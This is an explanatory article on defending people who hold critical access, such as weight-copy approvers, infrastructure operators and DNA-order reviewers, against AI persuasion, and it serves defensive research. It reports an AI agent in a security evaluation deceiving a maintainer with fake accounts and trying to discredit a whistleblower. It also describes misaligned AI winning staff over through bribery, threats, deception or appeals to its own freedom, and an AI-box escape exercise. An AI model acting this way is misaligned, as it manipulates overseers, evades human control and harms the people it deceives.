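# Protecting people with critical access from AI manipulation

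## What does it mean to defend people with critical access?

Organizations often rely on a few people to approve, carry out or stop actions that can cause severe harm that is hard to undo. Protecting people with critical access is a proposal in AI security to concentrate defenses against AI persuasion on these people. They include staff of AI laboratories, officials, infrastructure operators and employees who screen orders for dangerous materials.

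In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at an AI company reviews requests to copy a model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training that anyone who has it can use to run the model. Copying starts once she approves a request. She works all day with an AI assistant that has caught several of her mistakes. One afternoon, the assistant recommends that she approve a copy to a backup site outside the company's usual network and gives its reasons. If the reasons are bad and she agrees, the company may permanently lose control of the model, because nobody can take back a file that strangers have already duplicated.

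A campaign to shift the opinion of millions works differently. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion on political questions with 19 language models, 707 issues and 76,977 participants. The outcome of such a campaign is the sum of many small changes in opinion, so it hardly changes if one voter refuses or never sees the message, whereas no copy is made if the engineer refuses.

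### Chokepoints and the people at them

The engineer holds critical access, which is the authority or technical ability to take, approve or fail to stop an action that could cause severe and hard-to-reverse harm. This includes people who have the ability without the authority, such as a technician who knows an administrator's password, and people whose job is to stop things, such as an analyst who can dismiss a security alert. A high-leverage individual is a person who holds critical access or who reliably steers someone who does. The engineer's manager may have no approval rights and still be a high-leverage individual if the engineer reliably does what he advises. Almost everyone advises someone, so the size of this group depends heavily on how strictly "reliably" is interpreted.

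Her approval is a chokepoint, a step that an attacker must pass and that few people or systems control. An attempt to move mass opinion has no such step. It is a diffuse threat, one that can succeed through very many people, none of whom is essential. Where chokepoints exist, a defender can try to draw a perimeter, a boundary around a known set of people and actions that the attacker must cross and the defender can watch. It is easy to overlook ways around this boundary. If a flaw in the company's software lets an attacker copy the weights without any approval, guarding the engineer leaves that route open.

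The risk also depends on how many people are at the chokepoint. Suppose *n* people can each approve a copy alone, and an AI system has the same chance *p* of persuading each of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one person gives way is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 percent, the risk is 5 percent with one approver and about 64 percent with twenty. The formula favors the attacker because it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, observe that a failed attempt could even lower the risk, since a specious argument may leave the overseer more attentive and less trusting.

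The boundary between the few and the many is blurry. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as naming "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" together as targets of harmful manipulation. Levy and colleagues leave mass persuasion out of their analysis, but they grant that it can also reach key decision-makers over longer periods. Officials who answer to voters are an obvious example.

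In July 2026, an AI agent made a real attempt on a chokepoint, though on a much smaller scale than the theft of a model. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where the maintainer had to approve the change. Levy and colleagues report that the agent submitted the code from one false account, endorsed it from a second, emailed the maintainer to press for approval, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. The trade publication SC Media reports that a 24-year-old, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the code. Schneier (2026), in *More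 Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, reproduces AISI's summary, which counts 19 such actions during the testing and ranks this one as the most serious. This is a single case, and the maintainer had help from Demir, whom a defender would probably not have included in a plan to protect the project.

### Sound reasons and manipulation

The engineer should still listen to good arguments. If the assistant has correctly worked out that the current storage is about to fail and that the backup site is safe, she should approve the copy. A defense that made her ignore such advice would itself do harm, so the defender needs a way to tell persuasion by sound reasons from manipulation.

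Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen supply most of the vocabulary in their review *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026). Its preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), starts with the broadest term, influence, which covers anything that changes an agent's beliefs or behavior. Persuasion is influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person can in principle resist. It can be rational persuasion, which works transparently through reason, evidence and sound argument, or manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting vulnerabilities in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation that induces a false belief, and Jones and Bergen call it strategic when the deceiver uses it selectively, in response to rewards or instructions.

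They tie the difference between sound argument and manipulation to autonomy. A person persuaded by a sound argument understands how and why her belief changed, and can endorse the change as her own. If she was manipulated, she may not notice, and if she does, she cannot make sense of her own motives.

With these definitions, the defender doesn't have to settle the dispute over whether an AI system can intend anything. Jones and Bergen leave it open and define deception by its effect on the target. If the assistant invents a fact about the backup site by mistake, the engineer ends up with the same false belief as if the system had made the claim in pursuit of a goal, and she may approve the same copy.

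The selective use of true facts is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no clear line here between rational persuasion and manipulation. Levy and colleagues group technically true but misleading arguments, such as those that omit crucial counterarguments, with lies and emotional pressure. Their view seems right for critical access, because an approver often sees only the facts that someone brings to her, and an omission can settle the decision as surely as a lie. AI manipulation, then, is influence by an AI system that works through deception, pressure or misleading selection of facts rather than sound reasons. This definition is broader than Jones and Bergen's, because pressure includes threats, and they distinguish coercion from persuasion.

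### Bribed, deceived or convinced

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) sorts the ways an AI system could turn an employee into three categories: incentives, deception and persuasion. Each corresponds to a condition the employee may end up in.

A bribed or coerced engineer knows the copy is wrong. She approves it for a reward, or because the AI system has found something compromising about her and threatens to reveal it. She then has a secret to hide, and hiding it leaves traces that an investigator can look for.

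A deceived engineer wants what her employer wants. She approves the request because she wrongly believes that the company owns the backup site. Calling the site's operator on a number she already had would correct that belief, and she would be glad to be corrected.

An engineer who is sincerely convinced may know exactly where the file is going and approve the copy because she has come to think it is the right thing to do. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of an AI system persuading employees that it is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, and that its welfare requires a freedom that current safety measures deny it. Such employees may become passionate advocates for the system, and they act in good faith.

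Sincere conviction matters most here because the usual checks don't catch it. If someone is sincerely convinced, a search for hidden payments finds nothing, and she may have her facts right. She can answer every question about her motives truthfully. She may also argue for the copy in a meeting and win colleagues over, which a bribed employee would be unlikely to risk. This goes further than Dassanayake and colleagues, who claim that such people act in good faith but not that they hide nothing. She may still become secretive if she concludes that her colleagues would block what she thinks is right. But she has little reason to hide her view while it is still forming, so that is probably when a colleague has the best chance of hearing about it.

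An AI's influence over staff may build slowly. Levy and colleagues distinguish acute persuasion, which takes minutes or days, from gradual persuasion, which takes weeks or months, and expect gradual persuasion to make acute persuasion easier. An assistant that has spent half a year casting mild doubt on the company's security rules may then need only a short conversation to persuade someone to break them. Dassanayake and colleagues add that a company will find it much harder to reverse a drift in the values of key staff than to patch a technical vulnerability.

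In practice the conditions overlap. A sincere conviction can rest on one false statement from months earlier, and a threat can be presented as part of an argument. From outside, an engineer whom an AI system has manipulated into a belief also looks much like one who reached it through sound reasons, and the belief could be true. Dassanayake and colleagues expressly decline to judge the underlying claims about AI welfare. A company that treated the belief as a symptom would be policing its employees' opinions, so it is better to judge the act. The engineer's job lets her approve copies under the company's rules, and a conclusion she reached alone with the assistant, however sincere, does not extend that authority.

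### The two adversaries

The adversary may be a misaligned AI, which Dassanayake and colleagues define as a system that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. The adversary may also be a person, such as a thief or a foreign intelligence officer, who uses AI to write, voice and tailor messages. Jones and Bergen call these two cases misalignment and misuse. The engineer might receive identical messages in both cases, but the defender's position is different.

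A misaligned assistant is already inside the company. It talks to many employees, has a record of being useful, and may have gathered personal details about them through ordinary work. But the company runs the assistant and can log its conversations, narrow its permissions or switch it off. A human adversary usually starts outside the company and has to pose as someone an engineer trusts. The company has no such control over that person, and limiting employees' contact with its own model doesn't protect them from a forged phone call. A human adversary may also have real money to offer. The two threats can combine if an outsider tampers with the assistant.

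The AISI incident fits the first description, though it involved no larger plan. The testers set the agent a cyber exercise, and it deceived the maintainer to try to pass. According to Levy and colleagues, nobody prompted it to do so.

### The proposal and its origins

The proposal is to identify the people who hold critical access and to give them a degree of protection that no society could afford to give everyone. Its supporters borrow from three existing models:

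- A personnel reliability program, known above all from nuclear weapons work, certifies people for sensitive duties and keeps checking that they remain fit for them.
- A two-person rule requires two authorized people for a critical action, each able to detect and stop a wrong act by the other.
- An insider-risk program combines an organization's vetting, monitoring, reporting and support in order to prevent or detect harm by insiders.

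An insider is a person with legitimate access who harms the organization, knowingly or not. Security practitioners often use the word more narrowly. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defense think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. The bribed engineer fits that definition well, but the deceived engineer and the convinced one don't believe they are betraying anyone, so a program built to find traitors could miss them. Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those used before an organization trusts someone, such as vetting, those used once the person has access, such as continuous monitoring, and the governance that supports the rest. Vetting can do little about persuasion that begins years after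 someone is hired.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, argues that neither a misaligned AI nor a malicious user would find it easy to manipulate people reliably, and that people who want to reduce AI risk could work on more tractable defenses. This objection is stronger when a failed attempt exposes the attacker, as it did in July 2026, than when attempts take little effort and one success is enough. Failed attempts may also be hard to notice because, as Dassanayake and colleagues warn, an AI system's attempts at persuasion may often look just like helpful assistance.

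The worry is older than language models. In 2002, a common suggestion was to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to a human gatekeeper, until people were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that a mind far beyond the human level would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. To test this, he played the AI in two private text conversations that year, one in March and one in July, with people who played the gatekeeper. Each conversation lasted at least two hours. He promised the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they kept the AI in.

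The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, and says he had followed in both tests, forbid real bribes and threats and don't count a gatekeeper who types the releasing words by mistake. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out, so the test covers only sincere conviction. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release and may not consult friends or refer the matter to a committee, which by design removes the protection that a two-person rule is meant to give. Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a later variation. He also remarked that under lax security a real AI could get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, who would be able to release it but have no authority to do so. Both parties had to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal. The exercise posed the problem clearly but is very weak evidence about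 how often a gatekeeper would give way.

In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues argued that a laboratory that uses its own models internally should assess the manipulation of its staff as a separate risk, alongside attacks through software. Research on AI control tries to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned. A year later, Levy and colleagues wrote that this research still implicitly treats human oversight as scarce but reliable, and seldom as a target.

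## Who holds critical access, and how many are they?

A defender who wants to protect people with critical access first has to work out who they are, and job titles are a poor guide. A vice president may be unable to do anything irreversible without the agreement of several colleagues, while a technician in the same building can copy a model's weights on a quiet Sunday. It is better to ask three questions about what a person can actually do:

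- Can she cause severe harm, or let it happen, without anyone else's agreement?
- How soon would someone else notice?
- Can anyone still undo the harm at that point?

The first question is about how access works in practice, whatever the rules say. If a second person countersigns every request without reading it, the first person is acting alone. Someone can also have less power than their position suggests. Levy and colleagues' risk model includes decisions that never take effect, for instance because colleagues overrule a research director who lacks the final say.

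The other two questions belong together, because what matters is whether anyone notices while the harm is still reversible. If a bad change to a server takes a week to do damage and a colleague checks all changes every morning, the person who makes such changes doesn't need special protection. She does if the damage takes an hour and the check happens once a month. Theft of information is the clearest case, since it is permanent almost at once and catching the thief doesn't make the information secret again. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

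People who pass this test don't all carry the same risk. Levy and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often a type of decision comes up, the chance that it goes wrong, and the damage if it does. A chief executive may decide on a major release a few times a year, while an engineer may review code every day, which gives a persuader many more openings.

### The five settings

To find the places where AI influence over human decisions would be most dangerous, Levy and colleagues started from an earlier meta-analysis by Stix and colleagues. It had found that scenarios in which people lose control of AI cluster around leading laboratories, the military and critical national infrastructure. From these, Levy and colleagues single out five settings:

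- safety-relevant research and development at leading AI laboratories
- the security infrastructure of those laboratories
- military decision support
- the development and use of autonomous weapons
- critical national infrastructure

Within each setting they look for four kinds of control: development (testing and reviewing), containment (permissions and resources), oversight (monitoring and incident response), and governance (policy and strategy). These are more useful than the settings for drawing up a list of people with critical access, because they lead to questions that can be answered with names, such as who can grant a permission or who receives an alert.

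The five settings leave out the people who screen DNA orders, because Levy and colleagues are concerned with control over AI itself. The settings also don't obviously cover the open-source maintainer whom an AI agent pressed to accept malicious code in July 2026, although that incident opens their paper.

### AI laboratories

The security engineer who approves copies of the weights easily meets the test for critical access. RAND, a US research organization, warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

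It is harder to say who else can reach the weights. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained commitments about protecting against insiders, and the forum discussion *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* includes a dispute over who counted as an insider. One participant argued that it would be a stretch to include everyone at a partner organization, such as Amazon or Google, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights. That may be the right reading of the policy, but a list of people with critical access should still include any cloud provider employee who can copy the weights alone and unnoticed.

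Who holds critical access over release decisions depends on the kind of release. When a company offers a model over the internet, outsiders may notice a problem within hours and the company can withdraw the model, but it can't withdraw published weights. An executive also formally answers to a board. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and that he quickly returned after employees made clear they considered him uniquely able to lead the company. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that a board can overrule an executive just because the bylaws allow it.

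Levy and colleagues wrote five laboratory scenarios, each about a different person: a chief executive relaxes safety standards under pressure, a research director drops a promising safety program, an engineer accepts a vulnerable code change, a lead security engineer smuggles out the weights, and a security analyst suppresses important alerts. The analyst is easy to underrate because she doesn't take or release anything, but if she dismisses alerts, the others' actions take longer to notice. The research director is a borderline case. Her colleagues hear of her decision at once and can reverse it, but they may take a year to realize it was wrong. On a strict reading of the test, she stays off the list unless a dangerous release depends on the program she cut.

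Eight researchers surveyed for the same paper ranked the five scenarios by risk and disagreed almost completely. Nearly every scenario received every rank from somebody, though nobody ranked the research director first. Eight people are too few to settle an order of priority. Some of the disagreement came from different guesses about the monitoring laboratories already have, which is why Levy and colleagues want laboratories to repeat the exercise internally. Outsiders can suggest questions for identifying the people with critical access, but they probably can't name them.

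A laboratory could identify who holds critical access by starting with the actions that such access allows. Levy and colleagues suggest requiring several people's approval to transfer weights, modify sandboxes (the sealed environments in which a company tests its models), and change the direction of safety research or testing. For each of these actions, the laboratory can identify everyone who can currently do it, including people who were never meant to be able to.

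The list of people with critical access will often be longer than the laboratory would like, and shortening it has drawbacks. A forum post, *Implications of the AI security gap*, points out that under tight security researchers can discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Managers under pressure to publish or release products will be tempted to widen access again.

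### Government and the military

Most decisions by elected leaders don't meet all three conditions, and an ordinary member of parliament usually meets none of them. If a minister proposes a bad law, the legislature has to pass it, journalists read the draft, and a later government can repeal it. Orders to use force are the main exception. A head of state who can order a nuclear strike on his own authority meets all three conditions.

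Advisers take no official action, so they count only if they reliably influence someone who does. A workable rule is to include an adviser when the leader usually follows the advice and has neither the time nor the means to check it. A national security adviser qualifies in a crisis that leaves an hour to decide, but may not in an ordinary week, when other departments have time to object.

Two of the five settings, decision support and autonomous weapons, are military. Decision-support software sorts incoming reports and suggests courses of action, so a commander may rely on it for much of what she knows about the battlefield. If she orders a strike, her colleagues may have only minutes to notice a mistake. With autonomous weapons, the critical decision comes earlier, so the people who matter most may be the engineers who test the weapon and the officials who approve its rules for selecting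 targets, months before anyone uses it. Defense ministries could designate such posts in advance, as nuclear programs do, and then check whoever fills them.

### Control rooms

A control-room operator on a power grid may be able to cut off part of a city with a few commands. People would notice immediately, and in most cases her colleagues could restore power before the harm became severe. She passes the test only if her commands could damage equipment that takes months to replace, or if people would die before the power came back.

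Engineers who maintain automatic protection systems, which shut down a turbine or reactor before it is damaged, can be a greater concern than the operators at the desks. If an engineer disables such a system on bad advice, nothing visible happens until the plant needs it. A defender who lists only the operators will miss these engineers.

Continuous operation also makes the list of people with critical access much longer than the list of posts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk always staffed takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five or six allowing for holidays and illness. A control room with four such desks has more than 20 people on the list, not counting supervisors or maintenance staff.

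### The reviewers of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order control access to material that could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual checks. The company verifies a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when she opens an account, and her shipping and payment details when she orders. It also checks the order for sequences of concern, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

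*Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with providers and other stakeholders, reports that after a match, a human reviewer looks at the order and the company contacts the customer. The company asks for an export license where one applies, or checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence and the safety procedures to handle it. It then fills or cancels the order.

The reviewer therefore has to decide whether a sequence is dangerous and whether this customer should have it. The first question is technical, and she can compare the sequence with known pathogens. AI manipulation is a bigger concern for the second, because she is judging a stranger and much of the evidence comes from that stranger. The likely adversary is a person who uses AI, since the reviewer's job is to deal with outsiders.

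How well the reviewer meets the test depends on her company. If nobody checks her decisions, she can clear a flagged order alone, and the company may not be able to recover the material once it arrives. But turning a DNA fragment into a weapon takes much more work, so her mistake would remove only one of the obstacles.

Each company probably has few reviewers, although the evidence for this is indirect and concerns cost. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, says that screening tools are generally cheap but that human review of flagged orders usually needs highly skilled staff. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many respondents to a US government consultation named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told the public broadcaster KPBS (2019)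 that the price of making genes keeps falling while screening costs stay more or less fixed, and that a near match takes up the time of "a highly-paid employee". These costs give companies good reason to employ as few reviewers as they can, and a small provider may have only one.

Some companies employ no reviewers because they outsource the whole process. AEI notes that certain vendors offer "compliance in a box", which covers both the customer and the sequence. This leaves fewer people to protect, but a reviewer at such a vendor may make decisions for many companies.

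The rules for these decisions changed on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a national policy for screening synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after an executive order's deadline. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and recipients who violate it can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

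For the reviewer, the reporting rule matters most. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. So if a reviewer wrongly clears an order, someone outside the company will at least have a record of it. NIST has yet to standardize the procedures that determine whether anyone reads that record before the order ships. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. An official who could quietly change either one might affect every certified supplier, so she is a stronger candidate than any single reviewer for the list of people with critical access.

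The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A US Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on synthesis security. NTI wants Congress to merge the competing bills into one law that covers every supplier in the US market.

Elsewhere, reviewers work mostly from guidance and industry standards. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that Britain has so far only published guidance, and that ministers are considering a law that would require laboratories to establish that customers are legitimate and report warning signs. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards and finds they broadly agree that a provider should verify every customer's identity and,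 when an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

About 34 percent of the world's DNA-synthesis providers are in China, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. A complete list of reviewers would therefore span countries, and no single government could vet everyone on it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that conditions on access to the US market may spread screening abroad without a treaty. That would put more reviewers under common rules, but it wouldn't identify them to any government.

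### Why the length of the list matters

An attacker can try to manipulate anyone on the list. If each person has a probability *p* of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people gives in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with several approvers at one chokepoint. At *p* = 0.1 percent, that is about 5 percent for 50 people and about 99 percent for 5,000. This value of *p* is invented, so the table also shows results for values ten times lower and ten times higher.

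| Chance of swaying each person (invented) | 50 people | 200 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The middle column uses one of the few public headcounts in this field. Frazier writes that just 200 researchers led the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He is concerned with people whose death or capture would set a country back, so his figure measures talent and only roughly indicates how many people had access. Some of the 200 may have been unable to copy a model's weights, and the count may leave out system administrators who could.

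Public counts of control-room staff, DNA reviewers and people with access to model weights are scarce. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a published roster to choose whom to approach. Frazier thinks rival governments probably already have detailed lists of leading AI experts. If so, defenders may be the only ones who lack such a list.

The formula applies to attempts as well as people. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of 50 people, that is 5,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is back to 99 percent, assuming each attempt is independent and equally likely to work. A short list of people with critical access is therefore much less useful if they don't report failed attempts.

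The weakest assumption here is that each person gives way independently of the others. Colleagues read the same news and use the same AI assistant, so an argument that fails with one of them will often fail with the rest. For a given *p*, the chance that at least one person gives way is therefore lower than the formula implies, but the chance that several give way together is higher.

The number of people with critical access also determines what protection a defender can afford. Frazier puts the annual cost of witness protection at a little more than $80,000 per person. At that price, protecting 50 people would cost about $4 million a year, and protecting 5,000 would cost about $400 million. Protection against persuasion should be cheaper because it needs no bodyguards, but individual attention is still hard to sustain for thousands of people.

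### How lists grow

A list that starts with 50 names usually grows. An executive's assistant may send messages in the executive's name. A contractor may maintain the server that holds the weights. A system administrator who can reset an approver's password can approve the copy herself, and one administrator often has this power over every approver in the company. These people pass the test themselves, even though they may appear far from any critical decision on an organization chart.

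They may also be easier to sway if the company has trained only the people it considers important. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 well-prepared engineers each have a 0.1 percent chance of giving way, and the company then gives the same access to a contractor with a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one person gives way rises from about 5 percent to nearly 10 percent, so the contractor adds about as much risk as all the engineers together.

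AI is likely to increase the number of people with critical access. Levy and colleagues cite research showing that a growing share of human work is managing and controlling AI systems. An employee who used to write code may now decide what an agent is allowed to do, and so gain critical access without a change of job title.

Relatives usually can't take the critical action themselves, but they matter if they can sway someone who can. Suppose an engineer has three close relatives, each with the same 0.1 percent chance of being won over as the engineer, and that a relative who is won over then persuades the engineer one time in ten. Together they add about 0.03 percentage points to the engineer's own 0.1 percent. That risk deserves some attention, though much less than an administrator who can act alone. Frazier observes that witness protection covers dependents as well as witnesses, and a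 laboratory could similarly offer families advice and a number to call. The laboratory has no authority to vet or monitor relatives, and some influence will reach the engineer through people who aren't on any list.

A defender can also shorten the list by removing access. If the company changes its systems so that administrators can no longer approve copies in someone else's name, they drop off the list for that action, and nobody has to train or watch them.

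## How easily can AI sway such people?

The risk from a list of 50 or 5,000 people depends on the chance of swaying each of them, and so far that chance has been an invented number. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to study, such as how far an AI system shifts ordinary people's opinions in one conversation, or whether people follow a chatbot's bad advice. They have found that AI can be very persuasive, but using their results to estimate the chance that a trained engineer approves a dangerous copy requires several more assumptions.

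### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

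The AI systems did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had good reasons to try hard. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

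| Human persuaders | Number | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, their average effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

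The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

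These experiments show that someone who wants to win over an engineer by text no longer needs a gifted human to write the messages. They don't show that AI can sway experts, because the experts in them did the persuading and the people being persuaded were online volunteers.

### Why a shift in opinion is not a chance of giving way

The AI's average effect of about 13 points is how far people move, not the percentage who give in. Suppose the engineer approves a copy only if she is at least 90 percent sure that it is safe, and she starts at 50 percent. If the assistant moves her by 13 points, to 63 percent, she still refuses. If everyone moved by exactly that much, no one like her would approve the copy. The danger comes from the few who move much further than average, and we can learn little about them from the average alone.

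Two results give some idea of how common large shifts are. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. But a person who starts just below the midpoint of the scale can switch sides with only a small shift. In the first experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, and 7 percent of participants moved at least 40 points toward believing it. If 7 percent of approvers moved that far, a list of 50 approvers would almost certainly include at least one who did. But the participants in this experiment had chosen a theory they were unsure about, so they had no firm view to give up.

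Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading offers little protection when an attack needs only one quick decision, because an engineer who approves a copy ten minutes after the conversation can't take it back when her doubts return. A slow campaign to change her attitude to the company's security rules would have to keep renewing the effect. An assistant she uses every day has plenty of opportunities to do so, though the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations add up.

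### Can AI persuade people of false things?

Reasonable people can disagree about a policy proposal, so changing one's mind about it need not be a mistake. Costello and colleagues tested mostly false claims. They asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against it. A later fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

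In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory, the model raised belief in it by 13.6 points; arguing against, it lowered belief by 12.1 points, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. Participants who talked to the misleading AI rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and gained more trust in AI. Ordinary GPT-4o did about as well as the modified version.

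The safeguard that helped was telling the AI to use only accurate arguments. Under this instruction, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without it, and lowered belief by about as much as before. The increase shrank partly because the AI sometimes argued against the theory it was told to promote. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 did this most of the time even without the instruction, and participants who talked to it ended up believing their theory less. The other three models, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, mostly argued for the theory as they were told to and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

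An instruction to be accurate may limit a human attacker who rents access to a commercial model, if the model's developer enforces the instruction. It offers much less protection against a misaligned system, which may not follow such instructions.

Accuracy also offers limited protection when the facts are selected to mislead. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. The AI could pick out true but suggestive details and leave out the context. An approver who checks every fact an assistant gives her would find nothing wrong with such an argument. She would have to look for what it left out, which is much harder.

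Costello and colleagues also found that corrections work. In a second conversation at the end of the session, an AI told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that a deceived employee's beliefs may be quite easy to correct, as long as someone knows about the deception and reaches her before she acts. In the experiment, the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and corrected them within minutes.

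### From changed beliefs to actions

Defenders care about what people do, and beliefs are only a rough guide to that. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. So AI can change behavior, at least when people are asked to give up to £1 to a children's charity, but someone asked to break a security rule has more reason to stop and think.

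Costello and colleagues found a larger gap between belief and action. In the experiment with four models, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. The three models that usually complied raised private belief a great deal, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public because being wrong there is embarrassing.

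If the same holds at work, it both helps and hurts the defender. An engineer who knows that colleagues will read her reasons may hesitate to act on a belief that the assistant has planted. But she may also keep the belief to herself, and her colleagues would then miss the early warning of hearing her argue for it. This remains a guess, because a post to strangers is a poor model for a chat over lunch.

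The experiment closest to the engineer's situation is also the smallest. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a security chatbot to help set it up. Each participant chose a password, configured the firewall, installed antivirus software, decided whether to encrypt the drive, and set the screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or leaving the drive unencrypted.

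Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, and four followed some of it. Participants rated the chatbot as untrustworthy in about 61 percent of the bad-advice tasks that were rated, compared with 19 percent of the good-advice tasks. Several noticed that something was wrong but followed the advice anyway. One had little confidence in the firewall instructions but, having no experience with firewalls, followed them. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made of the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

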